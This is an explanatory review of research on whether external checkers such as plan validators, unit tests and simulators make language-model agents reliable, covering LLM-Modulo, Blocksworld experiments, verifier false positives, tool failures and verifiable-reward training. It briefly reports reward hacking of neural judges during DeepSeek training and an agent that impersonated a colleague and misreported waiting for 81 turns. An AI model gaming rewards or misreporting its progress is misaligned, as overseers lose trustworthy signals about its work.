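# Whether tools and environment feedback give language-model agents the verification they lack

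## What language models are said to lack, and how an outside check could supply it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers now often run such models as agents. Ordinary software calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions it requests (such as running a program, searching for a phrase or sending a message) and feeds the results back as new text. The model, its tools and the surrounding software form a composite system, which may succeed at things that the model cannot do alone.

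Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether language models can plan and whether they can tell when a plan is wrong. Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to a goal when the actions affect one another. Sceptics hold that models retrieve plausible answers and cannot check them. A common reply is that an agent need not check its own work, because compilers, test suites, proof checkers, search results and the world itself provide that check. Some people also find these limits reassuring for safety, reasoning that a system that cannot plan or check plans cannot carry out a dangerous one.

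### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, gave the sceptical view its usual name, "approximate retrieval". In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he argues that a database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. The model therefore cannot guarantee that it will repeat even a text from its training exactly, but for the same reason it can produce text that nobody has written before. In his account, the model recombines patterns without searching through possible solutions or testing any of them.

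Kambhampati divides planning into two parts. A planner must know which actions exist, what each requires and what each changes, and it must then arrange actions in a sequence where none spoils the conditions for a later one. Language models supply plenty of the knowledge, and Kambhampati thinks many people mistake this for the ability to arrange it. A model's "wedding plan" reads well because nobody tries to execute it line by line. As evidence, he cites puzzles in which his group renamed the objects and actions but left the logic alone. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, while conventional planning programs still solved the puzzles easily.

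Another argument concerns computing time. In the position paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) point out that a model spends the same time on each next token however hard the question is, whereas some logical questions need a search of unlimited length. This argument is weaker against a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, because the total computation then grows with the text. They respond that such writing changes the original prompt, which seems a weak answer now that long intermediate text is standard.

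### Why a retriever would be no better at checking

Most people expect checking to be easier than solving. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking a full grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a program can verify in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Even when checking is easier than solving, a language model that writes many bad plans may not be able to recognise them.

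Kambhampati answers that the comparison concerns algorithms, where the procedure that checks a puzzle's solution has fewer steps than the one that finds it. A system that runs neither procedure gains nothing from the difference. If it produces the words "this plan is correct" the same way it produced the plan, the verdict is another retrieved guess, reliable only where the training text contained similar corrections. If this view is right, self-critique, in which a model judges its own answer with no outside signal, will both accept wrong answers and reject right ones. His group reported both errors, including cases in which a model passed over right answers it had already produced.

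Later work narrows the claim. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) asked whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. The researchers proved that a transformer can learn to check this in domains where actions only make facts true, and in domains where every action changes each fact it lists as an effect. In these domains, the checker can tell whether a fact holds by comparing how often actions have switched it on and off. Where an action may "add" a fact that already holds, the count is unreliable, and the checker has to find the last action that changed the fact. The theory predicts that in some domains of this kind, a check learned on short plans will not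 work on longer ones. By the same theory, transformers can learn to check longer plans in many classical planning benchmarks. These results do not show that any particular commercial model checks plans, but they rule out a blanket claim that the architecture cannot.

The evidence on complexity also poses a problem for Kambhampati. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as solvers and judges on nine benchmarks. Judging helped more on Sudoku, 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) and mathematics than on questions of factual recall. Sudoku and 3SAT are standard examples of problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. If the complexity of a task made no difference to a language model, this pattern would need another explanation.

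Self-critique still performed worst. Models tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, and gained most from a judge of a different family. Part of the reason may be harmless, since models that already check their work while answering leave fewer errors for a second check to find. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, respectively. The sceptical view still matters in a weaker form than "cannot check", because a model's verdict on its own work is not guaranteed to be correct and is likely to share the work's errors.

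### The argument from outside checks

Kambhampati still sees a use for language models in planning. In the LLM-Modulo design, which he and colleagues proposed in 2024, a model guesses candidate plans and a set of outside critics accepts or rejects them, sending back reasons where possible. This is generate-and-test, an old method in computing, with a language model as the generator. The critics guarantee that an accepted plan is correct, but the system can find a correct plan only if the model generates one.

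Defenders of agents extend the design to everything an agent can touch. Set out with its premises, their argument runs:

- The model proposes a right answer, or a right next step, at least some of the time.
- The environment accepts right proposals and rejects wrong ones.
- Checks and fresh attempts are cheap.
- So the composite system is reliable even where the model is not.

An outside check is attractive because nobody has to settle what goes on inside the model. Even a model that only retrieves will do if the checker is good enough. Kambhampati concedes much of this, since he counts unit tests and simulators among the external critics he proposes, and he complains that papers on "self-correcting" models often overlook the simulator that did the checking. But somebody has to write that simulator. The 2024 position paper also warns against confusing acting with planning, because being able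 to call outside services doesn't assure that a model's calls will add up to the desired result.

### What a verifier does and does not provide

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, plan or action, such as a program, a simulator, a person or an outcome. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, and a complete verifier never rejects a right one. A Sudoku checker that looks only at the rows is complete, because every right grid passes, but not sound, because a grid with clashing columns also passes. If a puzzle has two solutions, a checker that accepts only the one in the answer key is sound but not complete. Proof checkers are the usual example of a sound verifier. Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, are less thorough, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) cautions that they can accept wrong programs and reject right ones.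 A wrong answer that the verifier accepts is called a false positive.

Here, an answer is correct if it meets the specification, a written statement of the requirements. A verifier for travel plans may confirm that every flight exists and that the total cost is within budget. If the traveller also needs a step-free hotel but the specification omits this, a sound verifier will still approve a plan with a hotel the traveller can't use.

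Wrongly accepting a step does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verify to Amplify* that rejecting a correct step usually means one more attempt, while accepting an incorrect one lets the system build on it. But soundness, which means never accepting an incorrect step, can lead to many more mistakes when a verifier has to learn the rules from examples. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules and one is right. A learner that follows the majority of the surviving candidates makes at most about ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept an incorrect step can make 999 in the worst case, all of them rejections of correct steps. Although an existing checker is easy to run, building one may be hard.

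Environment feedback, meaning whatever an agent observes after it acts, often contains no verdict on whether the action worked. A failed test gives a verdict on a narrow point, but something still has to judge what a web page, a new screen or a bank balance shows about the action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations contained evidence of the mistake, but nothing used that evidence to reject what the agent had done.

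That is an extreme case of a common failure. Wang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, annotate 95 failed runs of agent teams. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents use such evidence, but it does show that giving a model the facts is not the same as checking its work.

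### Repeated attempts and false positives

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is right is $1-(1-p)^N$. When $p$ is 5%, 50 attempts give a chance of $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A perfect verifier would pick out a right answer whenever there was one, so the model and verifier together would solve the problem about 92% of the time.

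Now let the verifier accept every right answer and also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are right and pass. Of the 950 wrong ones, between 47 and 48 pass too. Only about 51% of the accepted answers are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for this ceiling:

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones. The number of attempts does not appear. More attempts make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, and do nothing to make the accepted answer likelier to be right. The ceiling is very sensitive to how rare right answers are, as these values show for a verifier that never rejects one:

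| Right attempts | 5% of wrong attempts pass | 1% pass | 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% of accepted answers right | 96% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |

So a checker that works well on easy problems may be nearly worthless on hard ones, where people most want its help. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) concluded that if a weak model's accepted answers are right less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by trying again, however much computing it uses. They also assigned a penalty to false positives, such as a hidden bug in released software, and found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and an answer the checker accepts on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

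Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that rejects half the right answers but never accepts a wrong one still yields a right answer within 50 attempts about 72% of the time, and within 100 about 92%.

$f$ also depends on the model being checked. On a standard set of short programming exercises, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to catch. Adding more judges does not reliably solve this. In one set of wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges.

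A verifier can't help if every attempt is wrong, because it has no right answer to accept. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about methods that check only finished answers. An average success rate can hide the problem. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved an average mathematics problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer for 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Almost all the benefit of retries comes from problems that the model sometimes gets right.

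### Checking step by step

Agents mostly face long tasks, where an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Without checks, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task with probability $0.95^{50}$, about 8%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to show how small improvements in per-step accuracy let a model finish much longer tasks. At 95% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps; at 99%, about 69 steps; at 99.9%, nearly 700.

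With a perfect check after each step and up to two retries, a step fails only if all three attempts are wrong, which happens with probability $0.05^3$, or one time in 8,000. All 50 steps then succeed about 99% of the time. Much of the gain comes from the timing of the check. With a perfect check only at the end, the system would need on average 13 complete runs, or 650 steps, to get one right, compared with about 53 steps when it checks each one.

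Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even if the generator has only a small chance of producing a correct next step, a good verifier and enough retries make a fully correct sequence likely, as long as that chance is never zero. To count as correct, a step must make progress as well as be valid. A robot that rolls back and forth between two rooms makes only legal moves but never reaches its goal. Fadeeva and colleagues describe the same failure in mathematics, where a model can restate the problem and earn a high score for a true statement without getting closer to an answer.

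The increase from 8% to 99% depends on three assumptions: errors are independent, the check is perfect, and the system can undo a bad step.

The assumption that errors are independent fails most badly when the model always gets one particular step wrong. The success rate is then zero, however many retries the system allows, and *LEAD* (2026) reports that majority voting does not fix this. Mistakes also make further mistakes more likely. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where independent errors would imply 33%. Models can also do better than independence implies, because they sometimes notice and repair their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, finds results both above and below what the simple formula predicts.

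Errors that an imperfect check misses also compound. If the step-by-step verifier lets through one in five wrong steps, the same 50-step task succeeds about 59% of the time, which is far better than 8% but still unreliable.

Suppose that ten of the 50 steps are payments, sent messages or deletions that the system cannot undo. Even with perfect checks and retries on the other 40, the success rate falls to about 60%. A check made after an irreversible step can detect an error but cannot reverse it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring a saved copy of the agent would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

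Outside checks can plainly turn a poor guesser into a dependable system, then, and under slightly different conditions the same loop delivers errors with a stamp of approval. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, say that any generate-and-test system raises the question of who does the verifying, and with what guarantees. For an agent at work in a particular setting, that breaks down into three questions:

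- **Does the check measure the goal?** A verifier can be sound by its specification while the specification leaves out what people want.
- **Does it come in time?** A verdict has to arrive before a mistake does damage, and before later steps build on it.
- **Can the model produce and use what the check needs?** It must sometimes generate a right attempt, put that attempt in a form the verifier can judge, and change course after a rejection.

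## Block-stacking puzzles with a plan checker

Researchers have used planning puzzles to study closely whether outside checks give language models the verification they lack. A puzzle's goal is fully written down, a short program can check a plan before anyone carries it out, and another attempt takes only computing time. These puzzles therefore mainly test whether a model can produce a correct plan and whether it can use criticism.

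### A small problem and its checker

Blocksworld is a puzzle about a robot hand that moves blocks around a table, one at a time. The hand has four actions:

| Action | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y | X is on Y, and the hand is empty |
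| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on X, and the hand is empty | The hand holds X, and nothing is on Y |

*Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with four blocks, relabelled here as A to D. A starts on B, B starts on C, and D starts alone on the table. The goal is to have D on C and A on B.

The obvious plan is to pick up D and stack it on C, but the second action fails because B is still on C. A more careful plan clears C first: unstack A, put it down, unstack B, put it down, pick up D, stack it on C. Every action in this plan is legal, but it leaves A on the table, and the goal requires A to be on B, where it started. A correct plan takes A off B and puts it back later, for a total of eight actions.

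VAL, a plan-checking program from 2004, finds both faults. It reads the plan and a description of the puzzle in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language for listing actions, preconditions, effects, starting facts and goals. VAL goes through the plan one action at a time and tracks which facts hold. If an action's precondition is false, it stops with an error message. Otherwise it updates the facts and continues. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is met. On the two-step plan, VAL would report that D can't be stacked on C because C is not clear. On the six-step plan, it would report that the goal is not reached.

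VAL checks a given plan against the PDDL description and does not search for a better one. It is sound and complete relative to that description, but if the description leaves out weight, VAL will accept a plan to lift a block that is too heavy for the hand.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

LLM-Modulo, the design that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed, puts a checker such as VAL in a loop with a language model:

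1. Software turns the problem into a prompt, and the model writes a candidate plan.
2. A translation step, which the model can also perform, puts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action is possible and whether the timing and resources work out. Soft critics judge matters such as style and the user's preferences.
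4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

A critic can reject a plan with just "try again", or it can list every error or suggest a repair. The controller can also word the new prompt to push the model towards a different kind of plan. Soft critics may be language models, but the guarantee of correctness comes only from the hard critics.

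People supply the model of the domain. Once for each domain, an expert uses drafts from the language model to specify which actions exist and what each requires and changes. The end user fills in missing requirements once for each problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting because it would take too much of their time, and because a person who knows the answer can steer the language model towards it without noticing. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

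The hard critics in LLM-Modulo can include unit tests and simulators, so a coding agent that revises a program until its tests pass is an example of LLM-Modulo. The sceptics recommended building such systems, so the agent's success doesn't refute them.

A language model may be unnecessary here, because anyone who has written a PDDL description for VAL can give the same description to a conventional planning program. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that such a program can use orders of magnitude less computation on problems it can solve. They defend LLM-Modulo for problems that no single formal description covers, such as planning NASA missions. For these problems, several critics each check one aspect of a plan and can at best report finding no fault. This makes the design more widely useful but weakens its guarantee, because a plan can pass every critic and still have a flaw that none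 of them checks for.

### Early results with GPT-4

The first results, now outdated, came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems that Kambhampati's group built to test language models. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), its Blocksworld problems were small, with at most five blocks, and most could be solved in eight actions or fewer. GPT-4, working alone with one solved example in its prompt, produced a correct plan for 206 of 600 problems, or 34%. The best result Kambhampati and colleagues listed in 2024 was 59%, from Claude 3 Opus.

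Mystery Blocksworld is the group's disguised version of the puzzles, which changes the names but keeps the logic. For instance, one action is called "succumb" and requires a fact called "pain". Of the 600 disguised problems, GPT-4 solved 26 when given an example and 1 when not. Claude 3 Opus solved 8 and 0, respectively.

With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4's score rose to 82% in ordinary Blocksworld. It reached 70% in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane, but only about 10% in the disguised version of Blocksworld. VAL was just as reliable there, and every plan it accepted was correct. Kambhampati and colleagues attribute the low score to GPT-4's difficulty in producing plausible candidates under the unfamiliar names, which left VAL with almost no correct plans to accept.

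These figures show how well models from 2023 and 2024 could plan with a perfect checker. Newer models can solve many planning puzzles without tools.

### Travel plans and calendars

Everyday planning has messier requirements. On a travel benchmark where the best prompting methods had given GPT-3.5 Turbo a success rate of 0.7%, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that automatic critics raised the rate about sixfold, which is still only around 4%. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, then ran a larger test with newer models, four kinds of task and up to ten rounds:

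| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full travel itineraries | 8% | 24% | 4% | 25% |
| Routes through several cities | 3% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Meetings with friends across a city | 49% | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| Finding a free slot in calendars | 56% | 83% | 73% | 89% |

The gains are smaller when the model rarely produces a correct answer. On the hardest problems in the set, 200 routes through ten cities, critics raised GPT-4o from no correct answers to six and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from eight to 15. The smaller GPT-4o-mini still got none right.

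In one example, a user asks for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, for at most $1,400. GPT-4o-mini books a "Cozy Brooklyn Room - Next to Pratt Institute". The critics flag the room's minimum stay and a third-day breakfast that is not in the data. The room's name puts it in New York, but the critics don't flag this, presumably because the benchmark's database lists the room under Myrtle Beach. Because the critics check the plan against a database, they could accept a plan that leaves the traveller without a place to stay.

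The other tasks have similar gaps. In the meetings task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides the format check tests whether each planned meeting can take place. As described, it would pass a plan to meet one friend out of ten. In the calendar task, the benchmark's original scoring program was sound but incomplete, because it accepted only the single answer in its key even when a problem had several. Gundawar and colleagues had to rewrite it. They also found that GPT-4-Turbo could write critics that worked after minor corrections, which makes critics less work to build, though somebody still has to decide what they should check.

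In their most telling variation, the software deleted rooms from the prompt after a critic had rejected them for requiring a minimum stay longer than the visit. GPT-4o's score on full itineraries rose from 21% to 36%. The model had already received the objections in words, so the improvement suggests that it was not making full use of them.

### Self-critique, outside critique and plain repetition

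A loop with a verifier gives the model three things at once: more attempts, a reliable verdict and an explanation of what went wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated them. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks:

- **Game of 24:** combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, the answer 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 works, while 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 gives 12.
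- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network, with a fixed number of colours, so that no two linked points match.
- **Blocksworld**, with plans checked by VAL.
- **Disguised Blocksworld**, also checked by VAL.

In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 judged its own answer, and the loop stopped when it declared the answer correct. In other conditions a sound verifier gave the verdict, together with no explanation, the first error or all the errors. Finally, the researchers removed the feedback altogether and sent GPT-4 the original question again and again until the verifier accepted an answer. The percentages are the shares of problems solved:

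| Task | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier, no explanation | Verifier, first error | Verifier, all errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

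Self-critique lowered the score in three of the four tasks, mostly because GPT-4 rejected right answers and then gave worse ones. In a separate test of its judgement, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans for disguised Blocksworld. Its overall accuracy in judging colourings was 72%, but most of the colourings in that test were wrong, so rejecting every one would have scored 76%.

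GPT-4's explanations were unreliable too. It objected to links that did not exist in the network and misreported whether an action's preconditions held. In the Game of 24, it sometimes correctly calculated that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

Ordinary Blocksworld is the exception, because self-critique helped there. GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans and accepted 19% of wrong ones, and checking its own plans raised its score from 40% to 55%, so even a mediocre checker can be better than none. The plan checker VAL did better still, and every plan it approved was correct.

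The last two columns support the paper's main conclusion, that most of the benefit came from generating many guesses and checking them with a sound verifier. In graph colouring, 15 fresh attempts did slightly better than 15 rounds of criticism. Without a verifier, taking the most common of 15 answers left every score within two points of the single-answer score.

But Stechly and colleagues go too far when they say that the kind of feedback made very little difference. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 scored 87% when told the first error in its plan, compared with 60% when told only that the plan was wrong and 68% when given 15 fresh attempts without feedback. The fresh attempts added 28 percentage points, while the best feedback added 47. That 19-point gap is hard to dismiss with 100 problems, though a gap of two or three points would mean little. GPT-4 could apparently use an error message when it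 was already fairly good at the task.

The results also support the explanation for disguised Blocksworld. If GPT-4 had the same 4% chance of solving every disguised problem, 15 independent attempts would have solved about 46% of them and 25 attempts about 64%. GPT-4 actually solved 9% and 14%, so its chance of writing a correct plan must have been close to zero on most of these problems.

### Showing the model every state

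All these loops check complete answers. An agent usually sees the result of each action before choosing the next, so it may avoid mistakes that come from losing track of the situation. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 Blocksworld problems from a planning competition. Many were much harder than those in PlanBench, with solutions of more than 100 actions.

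The study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, under two conditions, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem. In the direct condition, the model wrote a whole plan and a validator checked it. If the plan was wrong, the model started again without an explanation of the error. In the agentic condition, the model worked inside a simulator, where it could list the legal actions, take one, see the new state and go back to the start. The simulator also reported whether each action had succeeded and whether the state met the goal.

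The direct condition solved 65 problems (63.7%) and the agentic condition 68 (66.7%). The agentic runs used 5.7 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per solved problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved 87.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback the agent received. They argue that a coding agent gets an objective signal from a compiler or a failed test, whereas the simulator only confirms that an action was possible, so the model has to judge its own progress. They conclude that the agent lacked external verification.

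The experiment does not support that conclusion well. Both conditions had a validator for the finished plan, and the simulator signaled when the agent had reached the goal. An illegal move produced an error, much as a faulty line of code does. The agentic condition also let the agent see each state, list the legal actions, and start over. The study therefore measures the value of those additions when a sound final check is already in place, and cannot show what happens without that check.

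It also does not establish that the additions helped. The agentic condition solved only three more problems than the direct one, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The direct condition solved at least four problems that the agentic one failed, so the agentic condition must have solved at least seven that the direct one failed. A fair coin tossed 11 times gives a split at least as uneven as seven to four more than half the time. The direct condition was also a strong baseline because it was a generate-and-test loop. On the problems it failed, it typically made 15 attempts before time ran out.

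The explanation may still be partly right. The state doesn't show an agent how far away the goal is, and the number of goal conditions already met can be a misleading measure of progress. In the four-block example, A starts on B, and an agent that never moves A off B can't finish. Göbel and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the feedback, which would test their idea directly.

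Their best evidence is six runs in which the agent declared the problem unsolvable and stopped early. The direct condition produced valid plans for four of those problems, so at least four of the declarations were false. Had the agent solved those four, its lead would have grown from three problems to seven. The validator could not prevent these errors because it checks plans, and the agent had submitted a claim that no plan exists. To check such a claim, a program would have to rule out every possible plan, which can take far longer than checking one.

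Göbel and colleagues also suspect that the model was recalling solutions. Its plans were often shorter than those of a version of Fast Downward that keeps shortening its plans until time runs out. But the model may instead have used a simple method that also produces short plans, which is to remove only the blocks in the way and build each tower from the bottom. The study did not repeat the test with disguised names, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

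### Going round in circles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With three pegs and $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so eight disks need 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on the puzzle. Each model either wrote out the whole solution at once or made one move at a time through a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models could see all their earlier moves.

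With the tool, success collapsed at fewer disks than when the models wrote out the whole solution. The agents fell into loops, returning to positions they had already visited and often repeating the same moves from there. With eight disks, they did this about 40% of the time.

The tool correctly checked whether moves were legal, but almost any useless sequence of moves in the Tower of Hanoi is legal. Comparing each new position with the earlier ones would have caught the loops at once, but the setup had no such check. Writing out the whole solution may also have been easier because the sequence is famous and follows a regular pattern, whereas an agent that has left the pattern must recover from an unfamiliar position. The evidence is thin because it comes from single runs of two now-old models on one puzzle, but it does show that an agent can receive correct, immediate feedback and still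 get no closer to the goal.

### Finding another way when a tool fails

An agent's good plan may also stop working for reasons outside its control. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) built 830 questions that agents had to answer by calling functions from a library of 4,450. Every question had at least two separate routes to the answer. In one condition, the software disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and plainly told the agent to try a different one.

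Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions when all the functions worked and 41.1% when one failed. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%. The error message was true, clear and immediate, so the difficulty was in finding an alternative function. In more than half of each model's failed attempts, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions it needed, the failure reduced its accuracy only slightly. As in disguised Blocksworld, the agents were told that an attempt had failed but often could not produce a better one.

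Newer models have the same trouble on harder tests. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six models with downloadable weights on tasks that chain several simulated tools together. A tool could fail openly, with an error message, or silently, by returning a wrong result in the right format, such as a negative number of items in stock. The failure could also be one-time or permanent.

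Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks when every tool worked. Its score fell to 49% with a single open failure, 27% with a permanent open one, and about 6% with either kind of silent failure. A prompt warning that tools might fail, with advice on how to recover, raised its score to 75.5% for single open failures but only to 25–28% for silent ones. An agent that relies on its environment for verification has no protection against false answers from that environment unless it can detect them some other way.

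Part of the remedy can come from outside the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes monitors that attach a note to a tool's result. The note identifies the expected property that the result violates and the tools that could help. Across four models, these notes raised success on the *When Tools Fail* tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Somebody has to specify the expected properties in advance, as with preconditions in PDDL.

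Advice can also do harm. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, had agents file a report and open an issue in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, while some tools returned errors. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 142 of 216 runs after a neutral reminder to take another turn, and in 124 after specific advice about the unfinished steps. In the 20 cases where only the neutral reminder led to success, the service had refused requests for one or five seconds. The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked, and in these cases the agents that received it stopped without calling another tool. In another experiment, a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, lost 17 successes to such advice and gained none.

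In later experiments with a revised recovery policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, so further advice could not improve their completion rate on these cases. The ordinary software around them already tracked which operations had taken place and prevented duplicates. The prompt also supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the agents had to follow a procedure through temporary errors rather than work out a new plan.

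## Reasoning models trained on checked answers

In the block-stacking experiments, the checker judged each plan as the model produced it. Developers can also use a checker during training, when a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. They call the resulting systems reasoning models. These models write a long stretch of intermediate text before answering, and after training they can work without a checker.

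### How the training works

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that an automatic checker has accepted. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed early account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and a collection of mathematics, programming and logic problems that a program could mark. Training repeated four steps:

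1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question, each with intermediate text and a final answer.
2. A program marks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on prepared tests. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required layout.
3. The software compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same question.
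4. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. A limit on each adjustment keeps the model from changing too much at once.

The comparison produces a number called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question.

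DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of training, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million marked attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's intermediate text also grew longer and began to include rechecks and changes of approach, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples of either.

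DeepSeek called this version DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company graded answers to reasoning problems with fixed rules because it had found that models learn to exploit neural networks used as judges, a form of reward hacking. The finished DeepSeek-R1 also learned from example conversations and from neural networks that judged helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training rounds, because longer use risked reward hacking.

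### The verifier's signal inside the model

Kambhampati and colleagues describe this training as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters, much as a program is translated once, before it runs. In their account, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards moves the LLM-Modulo loop into training. The model still guesses and an outside program still tests the guesses, but the results change the model's later guesses. The sceptics can therefore credit the improvement to the verifier.

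Unlike a compiled program, which should do exactly what the original did, a model trained on a checker's verdicts doesn't have the checker's guarantee of correctness. Training with VAL, which rejects every invalid plan, only makes a model write invalid plans less often.

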